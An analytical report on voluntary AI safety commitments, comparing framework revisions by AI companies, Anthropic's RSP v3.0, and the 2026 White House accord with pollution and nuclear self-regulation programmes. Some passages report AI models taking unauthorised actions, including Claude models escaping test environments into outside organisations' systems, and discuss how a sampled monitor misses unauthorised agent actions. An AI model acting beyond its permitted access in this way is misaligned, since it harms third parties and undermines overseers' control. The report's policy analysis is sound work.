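A company can avoid breaking an inconvenient commitment by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues noticed this when two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | No promise of outside testing |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
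| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee safety | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gives doubled speed as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research | Gives no figure |
| Google DeepMind | No mention of rivals' risks in release decisions | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors |

OpenAI also dropped a promise between versions of its framework. The first version set up a dedicated workstream to look for new kinds of risk, but the version Stelling and colleagues scored had no equivalent.

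Some revisions may be improvements. A company can learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or keep a practice while describing it more briefly. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies were correcting mistakes or weakening their commitments.

By mid-2026, companies had retreated from the most important promise in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. The experts pointed to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable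 replacement.

Clauses about competitors have a reasonable justification. They protect a careful company from rivals that free-ride on its restraint, and a pause may do little good if another company releases an equally dangerous model the following week. But if every company has such a clause, they can all keep lowering their safeguards without breaking their frameworks. Once one developer lowers its safeguards, the others can cite that as grounds for lowering theirs, and the first can then cite them to go lower still.

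Companies have also gone back on limits outside their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract. This is fairly strong evidence that a company will sometimes keep a voluntary commitment even when doing so loses it business.

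### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause training drew the most criticism, because the company had published the first safety framework and others had modelled theirs on it. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind.

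On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic will pause | No promise to pause |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic keeps a basic set regardless, and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
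| Protection of weights against hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public information | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

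#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

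The second reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company alone may be unable to achieve some safeguards for later models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

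The third reason is the strongest, because a promise that nobody can keep gives the public false comfort. The first is weaker, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept doing so. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. That reason is closer to the free-riding problem than to any fault in the tests.

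Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its other argument was that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a very expensive pause.

#### The critics' reply

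Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some said that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it, and had urged the critic to hold the company to it. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

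Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally. He said he had written about these policies mainly as a route to regulation, and had discussed "escape clauses" for cases where competitors didn't follow similar rules. He also asked for more specific evidence of who had promised what.

The text of the policy partly supports each side. It always had an escape clause, but in 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the company's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise therefore relied on a much firmer promise than the one the company gave up in 2026. The broader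 exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

Their view of the change was rather negative at first but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. They also note that Anthropic chooses its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

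The new laws did not prevent the change. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish their reasons. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so SB 53 may not have covered the company's promise to pause.

Anthropic has continued to revise its voluntary policy, and by 8 July had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Later that year it paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions, and then delayed its next large training run. Anthropic can evidently pause or delay training without a commitment to do so. But when it withdrew its commitment, outsiders lost a published condition they could use to argue that it should have stopped and didn't.

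## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Nobody can yet show whether AI pledges made companies safer, partly because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Pollution pledges are much older, and researchers have compared companies that made them with companies that didn't.

Voluntary programmes have a poor overall record. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel reviewed the management research in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (2020) and concluded that voluntary programmes alone are unlikely to improve environmental results much, while binding rules usually do. Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and also found disappointing results, according to a trade press report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak programme goals, since a company outside a programme may set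 itself harder ones.

Researchers have tested two mechanisms that could decide whether a programme works. The first is that poor performers join for the label. If outsiders can't see how a company behaves, membership makes a careless company look careful, and it can then do as little as the programme allows. The second is the threat of regulation, which makes a company's promise more credible if officials are likely to notice a breach and can punish it.

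### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the careless ones. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

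The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for emissions. Members had to keep reducing their waste and releases, but each decided which ones to reduce and by how much, so a member could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

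King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of the toxic chemical releases that American plants must by law report each year. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest were the comparison group.

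King and Lenox adjusted the emissions figures because raw totals would have been a poor measure. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They also estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, then measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

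Members turned out to be dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same line of business. This fits the idea that poor performers join for the label, but only loosely. The association's existing members adopted the programme together, so many of the companies in it in 1990 had not joined for its sake. The companies that joined later are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out. But so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox saw no sign of dirty companies rushing in. (Aragón-Correa and colleagues cite the study as showing that cleaner companies join, which reverses its finding.)

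Before 1990, the two groups were cutting their toxicity-weighted emissions at about the same yearly rate. The more important result is how much that rate changed afterwards, which the table shows in percentage points.

| Unit compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Individual plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |

Members' improvement therefore sped up less than that of companies that hadn't joined. The gap remained when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. On a second measure, which compared each company with others in its sector, members also improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

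The gap could have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start or already made the easiest cuts. The programme may also have helped in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as preparing for accidents. King and Lenox suggest that it may have shifted public pressure onto non-members, in which case part of its benefit would appear in the comparison group.

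The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have said publicly that its emissions had fallen sharply since it joined, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably wasn't the reason. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

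### A numerical target without penalties

Responsible Care might have failed simply because its goals were vague. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set specific goals for its 33/50 programme. It wanted American industry to cut releases and transfers of 17 chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% in 1992 and 50% in 1995.

The EPA invited about 8,100 companies over several years. Roughly 1,300 joined, but they had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. The target was national, so no company had to promise a particular reduction, and any company could drop out without penalty. Companies that joined got certificates and a mention in the EPA's reports. Innes and Sam (2008) note earlier findings that the motives for joining included green marketing and potential legal liability.

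According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was three years older than the programme, so the total included cuts that companies had made before it began. Some of the chemicals were also due to be phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1990 Congress had listed the chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, which gave companies reason to expect binding limits whether or not they joined the programme.

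Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from these other causes. They studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join in 1991. They concluded that the fall in emissions up to 1995 came from a trend independent of the programme, whereas an earlier study had credited the programme.

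Four years later, Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined the programme. Some of the plants had made their own commitments to the EPA. Those plants did not cut the 17 chemicals by more than statistically similar plants that had made no commitment.

If a parent company joined and then ordered cuts at all its plants, that design would show no effect from the programme, because the committed and uncommitted plants would improve together. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had not joined, and did find a significant decline linked to participation. Vidovic and Khanna described the effect on whole companies as an open question. Emissions did fall, but the programme's share of the decline is uncertain and could be zero.

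A 2007 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed case studies of voluntary programmes, including the 33/50 programme, and found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It concluded that voluntary efforts have a role, but not where a government wants companies to change their behaviour substantially.

### When companies follow through

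Some companies do keep promises to police themselves, and the legal setting seems to matter a lot. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which ones improved their compliance after making such promises. The sites made them under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations.

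Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, which probably reduced free-riding. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because inspections after a promise make it likely that someone will notice if the company breaks it, while a threat beforehand can produce promises from companies that mainly want the threat to go away.

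Short and Toffel also found that sites with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-policing worked worst at the companies that most needed to change. They concluded that self-policing can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Studies of other programmes had similar results. By 2018, more than 300,000 firms had adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In most of the studies that Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed, certified sites polluted at least as much as uncertified ones, but two researchers found that the standard worked better where binding rules were stricter. The review found only a few studies of voluntary and mandatory pressure together. All of them had positive results, but so few studies are weak evidence for a general rule.

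Comparing early and late joiners can also give a misleading picture of a programme's effect. In a greenhouse gas programme run by the US Department of Energy, early joiners cut emissions more than non-participants, while late joiners seemed to care mostly about legitimacy. The review attributes the early joiners' progress to their previous records, not to the programme. Previous records could also explain why the first White House signatories scored much higher than the companies that signed in September 2023.

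Binding rules also need enforcement. The EPA's median fine for an environmental violation in 2008 was $2,300, which would do little to deter a large company.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best candidate for a voluntary programme that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

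The institute assessed its members' performance itself and had the backing of a regulator. Twice it passed an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had unusually few companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

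This evidence is weaker than the evidence on chemicals. Rees's work is a case study without a comparison group, and it is hard to separate what the institute achieved from what the commission would have achieved alone. The case does show that an industry body can hold its members to a standard when a regulator is ready to step in. This is consistent with King's later list of what effective programmes share, which includes pressure from regulators or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules.

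### How far the lesson carries to AI

AI pledges resemble Responsible Care in their design. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has stayed below that limit, much as chemical companies chose their own reductions. AI developers also share a reputation, because a serious accident at one would probably damage public trust in all of them.

AI is closer to nuclear power in having few leading companies, but those companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did. Most American AI pledges also have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them. The European Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market, so the nuclear example supports the EU code of practice better than it supports the White House accord. Short and Toffel's work is a reason for caution about the American review framework too, if companies join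 it mainly because they fear export controls.

The biggest difference is in measurement. Researchers could test the pollution programmes because the Toxics Release Inventory covered participants and non-participants in the same units and began before the pledges. A voluntary register would have been much less useful. Vidovic and Khanna cite research on voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts, which found that companies reported selectively and that the claimed cuts might be no more than greenwash. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

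Judging AI companies by the harm they cause would be close to impossible today. Toxic emissions occur every year and are measured in pounds, whereas the worst harms that AI pledges address are rare or have never happened. A reckless developer and a careful one can both go years without a catastrophe. King and Lenox had the same difficulty with chemical accidents, which were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Ratings of AI companies, such as those by Wang and colleagues, rely heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

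The incident reports that SB 53 requires are the closest thing to a mandatory register. They began in 2026, well after the main pledges, so they can't show how companies behaved before signing. They also leave out many near misses because legislators narrowed some incident categories.

Even with perfect data, researchers would have very few AI companies to compare. On King and Lenox's second measure, Responsible Care members lagged by about a ninth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary. A simple comparison would need about 1,200 observations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Observing the twenty Seoul signatories once a year would take 60 years to produce enough for their group alone. Researchers could detect a much larger effect sooner, but they would still need a comparison group of developers that had signed nothing.

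Legislators could fix part of this by requiring every developer above a certain size to report the same few figures each year, whether or not it had signed a pledge. These could include the number of days that staff used a new model before outside testers finished with it, and the number of times a model took a serious action without authorisation, under a common definition. Such figures would describe precautions and minor failures better than the risk of a disaster, but researchers could use them to compare companies. Publishing them might not change much by itself. According to Aragón-Correa and colleagues, one study of the Toxics Release Inventory found that mandatory disclosure improved companies' behaviour only when they were also able to improve and came under other pressure, mostly from their peers.

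## Why companies read the same commitment differently

The chemical companies in Responsible Care all promised to keep reducing their waste, but each decided which waste to reduce. AI pledges leave companies similar freedom, though usually less openly. Two developers can sign the same text, do quite different things and both believe they have complied. Divergent interpretation occurs when two companies, or a company and the public, read the same words as requiring different things.

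Companies read the same commitment differently because drafters leave terms undefined or don't make clear which models a promise covers. Drafters also don't state what evidence would show that a company has kept its promise. They use words such as "appropriate", which leave the decision to the company, and they give the same text to companies in different businesses.

### Which models a promise covers

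The 2023 White House commitments that mention particular models cover different models depending on when a company signed. For companies that signed in July, they cover models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and for those that signed in September, models more powerful than the company's own best.

Suppose everyone agreed on a scale of capability and the best model on the market scored 100. Company A made that model, company B's best model scores 70, and company C has never released a model.

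| New model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| A releases a model that scores 95 | Not covered | Not covered |
| B releases a model that scores 85 | Not covered | Covered |
| B releases a model that scores 105 | Covered | Covered |
| C releases its first model, which scores 90 | Not covered | Unclear, as C has no earlier model to compare |

B has to red-team its model at 85 and report on it if B signed in September, but not if it signed in July. Under the July wording, a rival's release can also remove B's duties. If B is about to release its model at 105 and a rival launches one at 110 the day before, B's model no longer exceeds the frontier. B could then say it owes the public no report, even though its model is as dangerous as it was a day earlier.

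Real companies also lack an agreed scale for comparing models. Both versions cover models that are "overall more powerful" than some other model, without explaining how to judge overall power. A new model may be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at science, so its developer has to decide how to weigh the two.

### Terms and evidence

The 2023 text gave no test of whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues' scorers sometimes disagreed. For example, two companies could both use independent experts to look for faults, known as red-teaming, even if one hired two consultants for an afternoon and the other gave a team of biologists three months and access to a version of the model without safeguards.

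A company could make a more precise promise that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that it will publish a summary on the day of release. Companies could still disagree about who counts as a biologist, but an afternoon of testing would clearly not be enough. The drawback is that 200 hours is arbitrary, and might be too few for one model and more than another needs.

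### Words that leave the decision to the company

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadline or common limit on risk.

One signatory could decide that outside testing is appropriate for every model that might help someone build a weapon, while another could decide that it is appropriate only when the company's own tests show something worrying. The second policy is circular, because outside testers are most useful when the company's own tests have missed something. But it fits the commitment's wording, and under the Paris Call only the company judges what is appropriate.

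Phrases like this have a legitimate use, because a drafter can't list in advance every case where outside testing would be pointless, such as a minor update that only changes a chatbot's tone. A drafter could instead make testing the rule and require companies to publish their reasons whenever they skip it. Companies would keep their discretion, and outsiders could at least see how they used it.

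### One text for different businesses

The 2023 signatories included companies that train frontier models and companies that mostly build products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to strengthen the protection of model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. Such a company may reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to do anything to keep the promise. A company that has only a few small models may conclude the same, but it has less justification for doing so.

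They recommend writing commitments for a particular company or for one layer of the supply chain, such as model developers or the businesses that build on their models. They also note that a later White House pledge, on sexual images made or shared without consent, adopted some of their recommendations. In that 2024 pledge, six organisations promised to source their training data responsibly, but only five made the promises about testing models. The sixth, Common Crawl, collects web pages for others to use and had no such models to test. This left less room for argument about what Common Crawl had promised, but the five developers' promise to remove nude images from their training data was still open to interpretation because it applied only "when appropriate".

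### The White House accord of September 2026

Nearly all these problems recur in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a roughly one-page text that President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. At a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing, Zuckerberg talked with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. He then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. The companies that would have to follow the accord therefore had a large part in writing it.

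Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. The accord therefore lacks two of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 signatories.

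The signatories agreed to set up four "layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, and Mascellino summarises the fourth layer in full.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
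2. **An internal team.** The company "empowers" a team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside assessment.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

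The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord set no dates or penalties. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

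Even the people at the lunch disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, according to Basu. Zuckerberg sided with Amodei on this point, saying it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. People who see the accord as a first step will expect companies to go beyond its words, while those who see it as the whole answer to AI risk will be satisfied once companies do what it strictly requires.

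### A minimal and a demanding reading

For each layer, a company could adopt a reading that costs almost nothing or one that would change how it works.

| Layer | Minimal reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Run a standard set of tests during training and before release, and filter dangerous questions in the public product | Monitor every model throughout training, including those that only staff use, and stop if one passes a published threshold |
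| Internal team | Give the job to existing compliance staff, who report to the head of product | Create a separate team with its own budget and the power to hold back a release |
| Outside assessment | Hire a friendly consultant to confirm that the controls exist and work as designed | Give an unconnected assessor full access and publish its report |
| Board committee | Have two outside directors read a short summary once a year | Have directors question the assessors without management present and order repairs |

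The minimal readings are plausible. The signatories promised "robust" controls without saying how robustness would be measured, and the phrase "areas like" leaves open whether the list extends to dangers such as a model resisting shutdown. A company could address only the three areas named and still comply with the text.

"Unintended ways" causes a different problem, because the accord doesn't specify whose intentions count. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to log into a competitor's system, and the agent does so. The customer intended the access, but the developer didn't, and the competitor never agreed to it. On the demanding reading, the developer's controls have failed, while on the minimal one, the model did what the customer asked and the customer is at fault.

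The same question arises in safety tests. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. In a hacking test, staff want the model to hack something, but they don't intend it to hack an outside organisation. Anthropic disclosed its cases, but a company that wanted to avoid doing so could argue that a model told to attack had behaved as intended and merely picked the wrong target.

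The word "empower" had already caused trouble in the 2023 commitments. Three years later, the accord used it again and still didn't specify any power the team must have.

The companies' businesses also differ. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but it also publishes models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its models on its own servers can monitor them after release, but Nvidia can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computer. It could conclude that monitoring "during deployment" doesn't apply to downloaded copies, or that it shouldn't publish the weights of any model that would need monitoring. Both readings are consistent with the accord, but they lead to very different businesses.

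For the board committee, a company listed on a stock exchange can use the exchange's definition of an independent director, which rules out recent employees and people who receive large payments from the company. A private company has no such rule. Even a director who meets the exchange's definition can depend on one shareholder for re-election, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

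### Two audits that both comply

The third layer leaves the widest gap. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai made this criticism in Fortune in November (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The article discloses her commercial interest, which is that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits.

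Two hypothetical developers, Larch and Quarry, each hire an outside firm in December and announce by the following summer that they have completed the independent assessment.

| | Larch | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The adviser that designed its controls | A firm that has no other business with Quarry |
| Models examined | Released models | Released models and those that only staff use |
| Access | Policy documents and a demonstration | The models, their activity logs and private interviews with staff |
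| Question | Does each control work as designed? | Would the controls catch a model that was doing serious harm? |
| Time | Two weeks | Four months |
| Result | A four-page summary for the board committee, with no faults | A published report that lists three unresolved faults and everything the assessor left out |

Larch gets a clean result because its adviser checks only whether the monitoring system is "operating as intended", and Larch decides what is intended. Suppose the system checks a random 1% of the actions that Larch's AI agents take. If the agents take a million actions in a month and 100 of them are unauthorised, the system will catch one of those 100 on average. The adviser would still pass the system because it checked 1% of actions, as Larch intended, whereas Quarry's assessor would have asked whether 1% was enough.

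An adviser reviewing its own work isn't independent in the ordinary sense of the word. Larch can answer that the adviser is a separate company with its own owners, which makes it external and, on a narrow reading, independent. The accord has no definition that would settle the disagreement and appoints nobody to settle it.

The accounting profession has had a similar argument. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron but earned more from it for other work than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits a listed company's auditor from designing that company's financial information systems. Larch's arrangement would break that rule if the controls concerned money, but the rule doesn't cover controls on AI.

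The accounting rule is a good reason to take Desai's criticism seriously even though she has a stake in it, and anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord. Her remedies warrant more caution. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work, and suggests accreditation where appropriate. Most of this is sensible, but requiring accreditation would send business to firms like hers and might exclude research groups that know more about AI. Desai acknowledges that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

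She also points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's procedures and evidence. The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so it can hire whichever is less likely to find its particular weakness. An auditor might confirm that staff review every alert but be unable to tell whether the alerts detect anything important, and an evaluator might show that the alerts work without discovering that nobody reads them.

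Larch may even benefit from reading the commitment less strictly. A customer who compares the two announcements sees that Larch passed its audit and Quarry has three unresolved faults. Unless the customer asks what each assessor examined, Quarry's more demanding reading has cost it money and made it look less safe.

### What the December dates settled

On 3 December 2026, sixty-five days after the signing, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

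| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
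| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the companies share one minimum or each writes its own |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

These dates are an improvement, because a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline and will find it hard to call that a difference of interpretation. But Larch could meet every date as easily as Quarry. It could sign a contract with its old adviser on 31 December, and its board committee could review compliance in January, before any auditor had found anything.

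The December statement also describes the outside assessor's job differently from the accord. Under the accord, the assessor checks whether the controls work. In the statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety sounds like a continuing job, and a broader one than checking a company's controls. A company could read the new phrase as a loose summary of the old promise or as a larger promise that replaces it.

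Similarly, the accord covers models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the statement covers "unexpected" ones. If a company's own tests had predicted that a model might break into other systems, and it later did, the break-in would be unintended but not unexpected. Officials probably meant nothing by the change in wording, but a company under pressure may still use it to argue that the statement does not cover the break-in.

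### When a model counts as released or as frontier

Two disputes in 2025 show how companies use this room for interpretation. Both concerned the promise in the July 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". Google and OpenAI had both signed the commitments.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, called it its most intelligent model and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish the card when the model became generally available. Google considered the model released only once the experimental stage ended, while its critics considered it released as soon as the public could use it.

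Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 on 16 April, twenty-two days after the launch, and critics complained about how little it contained. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible. Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model.

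OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, also without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model would not get its own report because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 did about as well as the older GPT-4o on standard safety tests and did not surpass o3, OpenAI's most capable model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that the improvements in GPT-4.1 made a report more important.

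The 2023 wording gives OpenAI a good defence. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4.1 scored about 55% on a test of fixing faults in real software, higher than any other OpenAI model listed. But Google had reported 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-4.1 was not beyond the industry's frontier even at programming. Under the September wording, which OpenAI had not signed, the case would have been less clear. GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's earlier models at programming but did worse than some of them on difficult science questions, and the text provides no way to combine those results.

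Google has a weaker defence. It presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its competitors' models, so it could hardly argue that the model was outside the scope of the July text. A model that anyone can use free of charge is also public in the usual sense of the word, whatever the company calls it. The drafters unintentionally gave Google its best argument by setting no deadline for the reports. Strictly speaking, the twenty-two-day delay in publishing the card therefore did not make it late.

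### Honest disagreement and convenient reading

Because outsiders can't see a company's motives, they can judge its interpretation by when the company adopted it and whether the company sticks to it when doing so is expensive. An interpretation that a company publishes before it has a model to release is more credible than one that a spokesperson offers after reporters ask about a missing document.

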